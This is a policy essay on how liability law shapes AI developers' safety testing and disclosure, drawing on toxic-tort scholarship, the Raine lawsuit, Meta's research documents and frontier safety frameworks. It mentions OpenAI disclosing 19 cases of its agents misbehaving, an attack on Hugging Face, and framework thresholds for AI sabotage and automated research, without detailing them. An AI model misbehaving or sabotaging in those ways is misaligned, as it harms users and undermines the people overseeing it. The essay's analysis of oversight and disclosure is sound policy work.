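The argument that liability discourages research comes largely from lawsuits over toxic chemicals. To win, a person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs research showing that the chemical can cause her illness. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, but Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that a manufacturer that does none will generally escape liability, because few others will do it. Government scientists had tested only 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated for cancer studies, and each study took six to eight years.

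Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and describes a corresponding "penalty for knowledge", because a manufacturer that discovers a long-term danger gives plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed, but it can't rely on that defence because plaintiffs typically choose where to sue, and a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short. Margaret Berger, another legal scholar, reached a similar conclusion in the same year, explaining why a company may decide that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose" (quoted in Ramakrishnan).

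The main evidence is that more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. That fits the argument, but Wagner only partly blames the liability rules, because markets and regulators also failed to reward testing. The figure does not show how much more research manufacturers would have done under different rules. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), Wagner added that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

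Ignorance protects a company less when the harm is quick and easy to trace, and Wagner accepts that her argument may not apply to such harm. Many chatbot injuries are of this kind. The tenant poisoned by the drain-cleaning advice can prove where the advice came from, and if the developer still offers the model, her expert can test it with the same question in minutes. Slower harms are more like the toxic cases. If a user's mental health declines over a year of conversations with a chatbot, she may need research on many users to show that the chatbot contributed, and the developer has most of the data.

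Ramakrishnan gives two reasons why the problem may be worse in AI. First, regulators can require makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test for or report dangers, but he finds no comparable regime for AI. In 2025 California and New York passed laws that narrow this difference a little by requiring frontier developers to adopt safety protocols and report incidents. Second, outsiders struggle to do the missing research. Independent testers such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, depend on developers for access, and many of their staff used to work for those developers. Outsiders can question a released chatbot, but cannot easily study a model that a company uses only internally.

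Ignorance protected some manufacturers of toxic products only temporarily. After research linked asbestos to disease, courts let people with cancer recover damages from asbestos companies without meeting the ordinary test of causation. An AI developer that avoids a test may still be sued when someone else later discovers the danger.

### The duty to test

Failing to test can itself be careless. Wagner wrote in 1997 that the law required manufacturers to test their products in proportion to the possible risks. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court treated asbestos manufacturers as experts who had to keep up with the science and test what they sold. In 1970, a California court found that a company had acted unreasonably by not testing the strength and thickness of tubing that doctors used in heart catheters.

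A lawyer analyzing another case, *Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool Co.* (1969), identified five ways to breach this duty. The AI examples below are illustrations, not decided cases.

| Failure | What it might look like at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| No tests, or only token ones | Releasing a model after a few dozen trial questions |
| Leaving out a reasonable test that would have revealed the defect | Checking for help with chemical weapons but not for dangerous household advice |
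| Testing too small a sample | Asking each question once, although the model's answers vary |
| Ignoring real conditions, including foreseeable misuse | Testing short exchanges when users talk to the chatbot for hours |
| Doing too little, given the risk and the cost of testing | Testing a model that can attack computer networks no more than one that cannot |

Wagner explains that a manufacturer that breaches the duty can still win if the plaintiff cannot prove that the product caused her harm, even when she lacks proof only because the manufacturer did no research. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would often have a related problem, because she would need to prove that the missing test would have prevented her injury. This is why the example can assume a 30 per cent chance of liability even though a jury might readily call the failure to test careless.

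Courts can close the gap by making the defendant disprove negligence or causation, as some have done when the defendant had much better access to the facts. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a case about deaths in a hotel swimming pool, California's highest court put the burden of disproving causation on the hotel, citing the parties' relative fault and the difficulty the plaintiffs faced. If judges regularly did this to developers that skipped an obvious test, the chance of liability would move towards the example's 80 per cent, and developers would no longer gain by skipping it.

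A developer that suspects a danger and decides not to look also risks punitive damages. The *Restatement* allows them for "reckless indifference to the rights of others", and an e-mail advising staff not to run a test because a court might see the result would be strong evidence of such indifference. Even so, Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argued that tort law needed to change so that companies would have to investigate what they had chosen not to know.

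### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability seems to solve the problem, since a developer that didn't test would owe the whole $40 million of expected harm and would rather spend $15 million on testing and repairs. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded more generally that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as is worthwhile for society.

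Wagner objects that he assumed injured people could get their evidence elsewhere. If people harmed by an untested product can prove the cause only 30 per cent of the time, a strictly liable developer again expects to pay $12 million and again avoids the test. Her objection is strongest for harms that are hard to trace. In the drain-cleaning case, strict liability would spare the tenant her most difficult task, which is showing what a better test would have changed.

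Under negligence, a company's incentive to learn about a risk depends on what courts examine. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, explain that Shavell considered rules under which courts judge only a company's precautions and rules under which they also judge its decision about whether to learn about the risk. He concluded that only some of these rules lead companies to learn the right amount.

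In a related paper, Louis Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can even make companies spend too much on information, because a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that remains. If the repair removed only three-quarters of the risk, the test would be worth up to $20 million to society. But a developer would pay up to $30 million for the test if it was certain to be liable without testing and certain to escape liability by testing and repairing. The extra $10 million is the remaining losses, which fall on the victims instead of the developer.

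Insurance can make a developer less willing to test. Without insurance, the developer in the example has a 0.3 per cent chance of owing $4 billion if it doesn't test. That might frighten it into testing, even though the average cost is only $12 million. If an insurer covers the risk for a fair premium of $12 million, that fear disappears, but testing still leaves the developer with a 20 per cent chance of an uninsured $50 million repair. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company with insurance may therefore refuse information even when it is free.

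This result assumes a competitive insurance market, full cover at a fair price and courts that make no mistakes. A frontier developer has none of these for the largest risks. An insurer could also make the test a condition of cover, and would have good reason to if the test cost less than the resulting reduction in expected payouts.

### Standard tests and open-ended searches

Developers choose which tests to run as well as whether to test, and the tests that look best in court may not prevent the most harm. A standard test covers a familiar danger and has a recognised pass mark. If most developers run it, leaving it out looks careless, and passing it is easy to explain to a jury. In an open-ended search, skilled testers look for dangers that nobody has yet described. The developer will struggle to prove that they searched well if they find nothing, and may be the only company that knows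 about any danger they do find.

Suppose the test in the original example is an open-ended search of this kind. The developer could instead spend $5 million on a standard test that prevents only $1 million of expected harm but impresses juries. The standard test would cut the developer's chance of liability after an accident from 30 to 10 per cent, and its expected damages from $12 million to $3.9 million. The developer runs this test because it saves $8.1 million in damages, although it costs $4 million more than the harm it prevents.

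The standard test also makes the search less attractive to the developer. After the test, the search would cost the developer $11.1 million more than it would save in damages, up from $3 million before, because the developer already has most of the legal protection it wants. The search would still have produced a net gain of $24 million for society.

A developer over-tests when it runs tests that cost more than the harm they prevent, because those tests help it in court. The developer in the example over-tests and still skips the search, so the number of tests or the total budget is a poor guide to whether a developer tests enough. The same lawyers who persuade managers to follow best practice may also advise them against a search with no pass mark.

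*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about keeping records. It argues that thorough documentation of safety work protects responsible developers from liability. It cites research on the security of nuclear plants, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which concluded that well-documented governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability. But nuclear operators work under detailed safety rules, so a court can compare their records with those rules, and American law caps their liability for accidents. An AI developer that documents a new danger has no comparable rules or cap.

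Kierans and colleagues also describe how formal compliance can hide a failure to look for problems. According to research they cite, Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" while companies followed their required procedures. This was a failure of regulation and organisation, and the researchers do not attribute it to fear of lawsuits, but it shows that a company can complete its standard checks and still avoid the most important questions.

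It is harder to establish whether AI developers behave like this. Ramakrishnan reasons from incentives and from experience with other dangerous products. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat frontier developers as entirely self-interested, but equally unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. A list of a developer's evaluations cannot settle the question, because the developer may have chosen a standard test to compare its model with others, to satisfy customers or to save money. Internal discussions would reveal more about its motives, but a legal reason for avoiding a test would most likely appear in confidential advice from lawyers, which legal privilege usually keeps out of discovery.

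### Publishing the weights

The way a developer releases a model can also make harm harder to trace. If the developer hosts the model, its servers can record users' requests, and those records may show that an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can run a private copy. Ramakrishnan observes that victims of a cyberattack would then often struggle to prove which model the attacker used, so the riskier kind of release could reduce the developer's liability.

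Suppose misuse of a hosted model would cause $10 million of expected harm, and victims could identify the model 80 per cent of the time. Publishing the weights would raise the expected harm to $25 million but reduce the chance of identification to 20 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $8 million if it hosted the model and $5 million if it published the weights.

Negligence can reverse that incentive because a jury may fault the decision to publish the model's weights. If juries would find the developer careless 20 per cent of the time for hosting the model and 60 per cent of the time for publishing it, the expected damages would be $1.6 million for hosting and $3 million for publishing. Ramakrishnan uses this point to defend negligence against strict liability. The argument depends on juries being much more critical of open release, and they might not be if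 the developer can show that it greatly benefits researchers and small companies. Because developers also publish weights for these benefits, publishing is poor evidence that a developer wanted to avoid being traced.

### Tests that cause harm

Some tests are themselves dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Suppose the test in the original example had a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident. That would add $5 million of expected harm and reduce society's gain from $25 million to $20 million, so the test would still be worthwhile.

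The developer would probably have to pay for the accident, because the harm would have started on its own computers and left records there. Its cost of testing would rise from $15 million to as much as $20 million, and it would test only if a developer that skipped testing faced more than a 50 per cent chance of liability. A developer can lower that cost by isolating the model better, but it may also drop its most realistic tests, which are often the ones that show what a model would do outside the laboratory.

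### What lawsuits bring out

A developer that avoids testing may still have to explain its decision in public. Jacob and Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence suits produce useful information about the defendant's behavior, because the parties argue over whether the defendant could have avoided the harm and how it compares with others in its field. Under strict liability, they mainly argue over whether the defendant's activity caused the harm, so customers learn much less about whether to trust it.

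This would explain why some physicians' organisations lobbied in the 1990s to replace negligence with strict liability, although the change would have made doctors easier to sue. Insurance covers a doctor's damages but not the harm to their reputation. Concern for its reputation could also make a developer test. In the original example, a developer that doesn't test has a 1 per cent chance of an accident. If a lawsuit after the accident revealed that it had skipped an obvious test, and it lost $500 million of business as a result, the expected cost of not testing would rise by $5 million to $17 million, which is more than the $15 million cost of testing.

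Jacob and Shapira explain that bad publicity has such an effect only if the information reaches many people, comes from a source they believe and persuades them that the company has a lasting fault rather than bad luck. The early suits against OpenAI have at least produced detailed allegations about its testing. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to keep looking for such evidence because it can increase punitive damages, and he cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls.

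Legal discovery can only bring out what a company has recorded, and the prospect of it may discourage companies from recording much. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed in an economic model that companies learn more about their products when they may keep bad results to themselves, including when they are liable for negligence. A developer that expects discovery to expose its findings is less able to keep them private, so the lawsuits that inform the public may also lead developers to find out less about their products.

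A developer that settles before trial may keep the most damaging documents private. This makes testing less risky, but it also makes it easier to hide a failure to test. Jacob and Shapira therefore want judges to consider the information's value to the public before enforcing secret settlements.

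## Does fear of liability lead developers to publish less about their models?

If a developer keeps a bad test result private, a plaintiff can still demand it in discovery, but only after suing. Anyone can read a published system card, including people who did not know they had a claim. Galasso and Luo's work on medical devices suggests that this difference matters, since public reports of harm made lawsuits more likely while hidden reports did not.

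People suing AI developers may struggle to find expert witnesses, which makes published results especially useful to them. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the specialists who could explain a model to a jury have worked for a frontier developer, and probably still hold shares in one or have friends there. A plaintiff without a good expert can still show the jury what the developer wrote about its own model.

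### One sentence, three arguments

Suppose the system card for the chatbot that gave the drain-cleaning advice contained this sentence: "The model recommended a dangerous mixture of household chemicals in 3 of 200 test conversations, and in 1 of 200 after we added a filter."

The injured tenant would use the sentence to show that the harm was foreseeable, since the developer could no longer say that nobody had thought of household chemicals. If a million people a month ask the chatbot such questions, a rate of 1 in 200 means 5,000 dangerous answers a month, and her lawyers would ask why the company accepted that. The sentence would also help her prove causation, because it shows that a test could find the fault and that the developer acted on the result. It could support a claim for punitive damages too.

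The developer would use the same sentence to show care. It could say that it had looked for an ordinary danger, removed two-thirds of the dangerous answers and told the public about the rest. If its rivals had never run such a test, it could present itself as more careful than they were. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Raine*. Its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, cites "the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases" as proof that GPT-4o passed its tests. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, which would make such evidence more important.

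The rules of evidence make the sentence easier for the tenant to use than for the developer. She may quote the developer's own statements against it. If the developer offers its system card to prove that the filter worked, she can object that the card is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. The developer may then have to call the people who ran the tests as witnesses and let her lawyers question them.

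The sentence could also support a claim that the developer misled the public. If the developer's website promised "safe advice for every job in the home", the system card would show that the developer knew this was untrue. A state attorney general could bring that claim under a consumer protection law, even if nobody had been poisoned. The sentence might itself be falsely reassuring, even if "1 in 200" was accurate, if each of the 200 test conversations contained only one question and the model did much worse in long conversations.

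Publishing fewer test results is not enough to protect a developer from deception claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. To show that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's website, advertisements and social media posts, including assurances to parents that the product is safe for teenagers. It also objects that advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI's warnings about mistakes helped it win. A lawyer worried about deception claims would therefore want the developer to promise less and would have good reason to keep its warnings.

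### The two scores for GPT-4o

*Raine* shows how a plaintiff can use a real system card. The family's *First Amended Complaint* relies on the card that OpenAI published for a later model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, about four months after Adam Raine died. According to the complaint, the card suggests that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o by asking one harmful question per test and recording the answer. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 per cent of the time in these single-question tests, but only 73.5 per cent of the time in longer conversations, which are closer to how people use a chatbot.

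The family uses the difference to argue that OpenAI created an "illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed a danger. To show what the company knew, they cite a blog post, published the day they first sued, in which OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and that it had learned this "over time".

These are allegations, and the two scores are weaker evidence than the family claims. Both can be accurate because they come from different tests, and the lower one does not show what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. The complaint alleges that OpenAI discovered the weakness either before the release or in the months afterwards. The family's case for punitive damages over the decision to release is much stronger if OpenAI knew beforehand. Otherwise, the family would have to focus on why OpenAI kept the model available without a warning.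 It is also unclear whether the "scorecard" in OpenAI's answer includes either score.

Unfortunately, other developers could conclude from this that they should publish less about their models. The family could make the comparison only because OpenAI tested an old model with a more realistic method and published the result. If OpenAI had published the new test results for GPT-5 alone, readers and the family's lawyers would have known less about GPT-4o.

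### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a model will injure ten people, each of whom loses $5 million. If the developer keeps a worrying evaluation private, two of them sue, and each has a 60 per cent chance of winning because discovery uncovers the evaluation. The developer expects to pay

2 × 0.6 × $5 million = $6 million.

If it publishes the evaluation, five of them sue. Each has only a 50 per cent chance, because the jury gives the developer some credit for candour. It now expects to pay

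5 × 0.5 × $5 million = $12.5 million.

The developer saves $6.5 million by not publishing. But juries might punish it for hiding the result, and if that more than doubled the average award, publishing would be cheaper. Publishing would also be cheaper if readers could use the warning to protect themselves. If the warning prevented six of the ten injuries and half of the four people still injured sued, the expected damages would fall to $5 million.

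Developers are therefore most tempted to stay silent about a harm when few injured people would otherwise suspect the model and a warning would not help them much. This may be true of a gradual decline in users' mental health.

Developers would still be tempted to publish less about their models if strict liability replaced negligence. Ramakrishnan explains that evidence of a company's culpability would still expose it to punitive damages and lead juries to award more for pain and suffering.

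### What the law keeps from the jury

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A developer therefore cannot make its test results secret by copying a lawyer into an email. But if a lawyer reads a draft system card and recommends deleting a sentence about household chemicals, the privilege will usually cover that advice. A jury could then see the test results and the published card without learning why the sentence was missing.

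Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if the developer strengthened its filter after the tenant was injured, she could not use that change to prove that the company had been negligent, that the model was defective or that it needed a warning. Without such a rule, a company might hesitate to fix a dangerous product because the fix could be taken as an admission of fault.

The rule has large gaps. It covers only measures a company takes after the injury, so it doesn't protect a system card published earlier. The tenant could also use the new filter as evidence for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim that no better filter was possible. Courts have also distinguished a repair from the investigation behind it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test the manufacturer had run after a crash. A court could likewise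 admit a developer's report on an incident while excluding evidence of the safeguard the developer added in response. OpenAI could try to exclude GPT-4o's lower score as part of its later improvements, but the family could argue that a test score is not a repair.

State courts have their own rules, and *Raine* is in a California court. California also excludes later repairs as proof of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) its highest court refused to extend this rule to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product unimproved just to keep the improvement out of evidence. That reasoning is convincing for repairs but weaker for publication, because a developer can install a better filter and prevent further injuries without disclosing the filter or the fault.

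A few courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which covers an organisation's candid review of its own performance. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington refused to let a malpractice plaintiff see the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed patients' care. Developers would benefit greatly if courts applied this privilege to evaluations, but few courts are likely to. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a ship operator's routine safety reviews. The court said that companies have many other reasons to carry out such reviews and would rarely stop because an opponent might read them.

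The *Dowling* court also said that the privilege, where it exists, covers only documents that a company expected to keep confidential and did keep confidential. A developer that publishes an evaluation gives up whatever small chance it had of this protection.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The best evidence that fear of liability can change a company's research comes from the social media industry. In October 2023, the District of Columbia sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for allegedly breaking the District's consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. Meta then demanded the documents back, arguing that they were privileged.

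Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the documents and ruled against Meta on 23 October 2025. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes two documents in which researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers saw on Meta's platforms. The lawyers' advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit".

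Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, under which the privilege does not protect advice a client seeks in order to commit a crime, a fraud or certain other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability in related lawsuits already under way, but said she was not deciding whether it had in fact done so. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

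Two California courts then considered the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion about privilege. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. A federal court found no sign that Meta had destroyed evidence, since the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) also reports that decision. A state court in Los Angeles held that the privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided that the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

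Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's ruling. In July 2026 the court refused, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). Her ruling remained in force, but because that test is hard to meet, the refusal did not establish that she was right and the Californian judges were wrong.

The courts disagreed mainly about whether Meta could keep the advice secret. Meta did not dispute before Williams that the messages were genuine, and the federal court's reference to earlier and later versions implies that some of the text changed. The documents are therefore good evidence that lawyers tried to reshape research because of liability. They are weaker evidence of how much research Meta lost, because there are only four of them and they record what researchers said the lawyers had advised.

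The lawyers had reason to worry. According to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, the jury in the first trial over social media addiction found in March 2026 that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube. An AI developer facing claims about teenagers' mental health is in a similar legal position. But Meta was already defending a large group of lawsuits when its lawyers gave this advice, and a developer that nobody has sued would feel less pressure.

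The Los Angeles ruling may matter more to AI developers than the Washington one. Under it, a plaintiff could tell the jury that a developer had kept an evaluation private, but not what the developer's lawyers had said about publishing it. Public statements by the developer would not necessarily waive the privilege protecting that advice. In 2021 a Meta executive denied that the company buried research it disliked, and Williams held that this did not waive the privilege because he had not revealed any legal advice.

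Milder advice seems to be common. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice say that lawyers routinely warn employees that courts may see what they write, and check drafts for language an opponent could exploit. They cite guidance for company lawyers, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Some of this makes documents more accurate, as when a lawyer asks an engineer to mark a guess as a guess. But the same review could turn "the model encourages self-harm" into "the model sometimes gives suboptimal responses", which would protect the company but leave its managers much less informed.

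In the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2 October), VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect AI companies' lawyers to "push hard to tone down the candor". They reason that the companies that warn most honestly also create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They acknowledge that the companies' own lawyers will present the warnings as a sign of care. The forecast is reasonable, but the column gives no example of an AI company's lawyer who has already pushed for less candor.

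### OpenAI's dismissals and incident reports

A week after that column, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides.

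Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR had published a detailed report on the attack in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denied this and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

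In their letter, the three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could lead the company to publish less, because a system card depends on employees being willing to report bad results. It could also make employees more cautious with outside evaluators, whose reports are one of the few checks on what a developer says about its own models.

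The dismissals are weak evidence about the effect of liability. Neither side in the ABC News report mentioned lawsuits as a reason. California had served its subpoena about two weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI reason to be careful about what its staff told outsiders, but the timing is equally consistent with the researchers having broken a confidentiality rule. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages to METR and the policies OpenAI says the researchers broke.

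OpenAI was also publishing embarrassing information at the time. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It did this while a state was investigating it, even though future plaintiffs could use the disclosures to show what it knew and when. Fear of liability therefore probably did not decide everything OpenAI published.

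However, OpenAI may have taken its legal risk into account when it made the disclosures. Once investigators can demand internal records, a company gains less from silence, and publishing first lets it explain the incidents in its own words. It is also unclear how many cases OpenAI left out of the 19 it published. California accuses the company of withholding details of incidents, but the figure of more than 80 in its complaint may count different things, so the difference between the two figures cannot be taken as the number of hidden cases.

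### Separating legal fear from other motives

Developers have reasons unrelated to liability to keep results private. A detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help criminals do the same. A description of training methods could help rivals, and a bad score can drive away customers.

The details a developer leaves out can help show whether it is motivated by security, trade secrecy, or concern about lawsuits or reputation. Security is a good reason to omit the exact prompts that led a model to give instructions for a weapon, but seldom a reason to omit how often the model gave them. Trade secrecy explains silence about training methods better than silence about a failure rate. If a developer publishes its methods but removes the failure rate, concern about lawsuits or reputation is a more likely explanation.

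Fear of liability is hard to separate from fear of losing customers, since the same result can upset both customers and juries. The Meta documents make it possible to separate them because the researchers recorded the lawyers' reason, which was that investigators and plaintiffs could use the research. The medical device reports make this only partly possible, because a regulator, not the companies, had kept some of them hidden. There is no comparable evidence of motive for the dismissals at OpenAI or its 19 published cases.

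Tracking system cards over time could help show whether developers are publishing less, but length is an unreliable measure of disclosure because newer models can do more and need more tests. The GPT-5 card disclosed more on one subject by including a more realistic test of an older model, but a single comparison cannot establish a trend. Disclosure laws could also make cards longer even as lawyers remove whatever the laws do not mention.

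Researchers could find stronger evidence by comparing model cards from before and after a lawsuit. Suppose a family sues one developer over self-harm, and its next card reports half as many self-harm results while its section on computer hacking stays the same length. If rivals that haven't been sued keep reporting their self-harm results in full, fear of liability would be a plausible explanation, though bad publicity from the lawsuit could have had the same effect. To rule out publicity, researchers would need a change that affected only the law, such as a court decision that made published evaluations easier or harder to use as evidence in one state. Developers usually publish one card for the whole country, so the effect of even that change might be hard to detect.

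## Do written safety frameworks protect a developer in court or expose it?

Unlike a system card, a safety framework sets out a developer's plans before there are any results. A developer that followed its framework can offer it as evidence of care, but a plaintiff can just as easily use it against a developer that didn't.

### What the companies have committed themselves to

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of catastrophe, and the second if it could replace the few experts able to design new ones. Another threshold covers models with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic will treat the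 last threshold, for automated AI research, as met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation.

For models that pass the weapons thresholds, Anthropic commits to safeguards at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters that block dangerous requests. For sabotage and automated research, it mainly commits to monitoring, security projects and published risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors.

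Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise it may pause but doesn't have to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company announced at the end of November that it had paused general releases of new advanced models.

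OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. A group of employees advises on each rating, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model.

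OpenAI's framework also says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* identified this provision as the most contentious. The framework sets conditions for this, including that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google's evaluations should give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, Google's internal councils review a safety case before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google says its measures will reduce risk effectively only if other developers adopt similar ones.

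Experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the company's automated-research threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, but a plaintiff's lawyer would show them to a jury together.

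### What a jury may do with a company's own rules

American courts generally let jurors see a defendant's internal safety rules without treating those rules as the legal standard. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which involved a collision with a police car answering an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that the police department's bulletins on emergency driving were relevant evidence of due care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's manual was evidence of what Wal-Mart thought ordinary care required. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may set rules for itself that exceed ordinary care.

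A developer's framework might require eight weeks of biological testing when a careful company would test for five. If the developer tests for six, it has broken its own rule but, under the Indiana court's reasoning, has not been negligent. A jury might well decide otherwise, because the plaintiff can show it the eight-week requirement in writing, while the five-week standard is not written down. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the two missing weeks of testing would have prevented her injury.

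Following a safety framework gives a developer limited protection in court, because frameworks address catastrophes and most lawsuits so far concern other harms. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic addresses harms outside its framework through its usage policy and separate research. A developer could fully follow either framework and still have no evidence that it took reasonable care when handling questions about household chemicals or conversations with a suicidal teenager.

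In a lawsuit over a catastrophe, the framework and the documents it produces would matter a great deal. Anthropic commits to explaining in each risk report why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to admitting when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Such an explanation is close to a published Hand formula analysis. It could persuade a judge that the company weighed the right things, but Wright's work suggests it could also anger a jury. The argument that rivals would have created the same danger anyway is unlikely to persuade the people who were hurt.

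Dated versions of a safety framework help jurors avoid judging a company's past decisions with hindsight. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, sympathises with jurors who must decide whether a company chose its evaluations reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was new and disorderly. A framework from that year at least records what the company thought adequate at the time. Comparing it with later versions also shows which commitments the company removed.

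### Standards, custom and window dressing

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law. American courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was common, so a court could look to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework even though no statute requires developers to follow it. They cite The T.J. Hooper, in which a tug owner was held liable for not having working radios on its tugs, even though most tug operators didn't provide them.

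The argument is right about what courts may consider, but "legal force" is an overstatement. The tug case lets courts demand more care than an industry customarily takes, so they can also demand more than NIST recommends. A developer that ignored NIST altogether would look careless, while one that followed it would have some evidence of care, though little on testing, for which NIST sets no pass marks. Kierans and colleagues want the next version to be more demanding. They would add a record of how a company weighed safety against other aims, guidance on avoiding "strategic overlooking", and safeguards against leaving decisions about risk to automated procedures.

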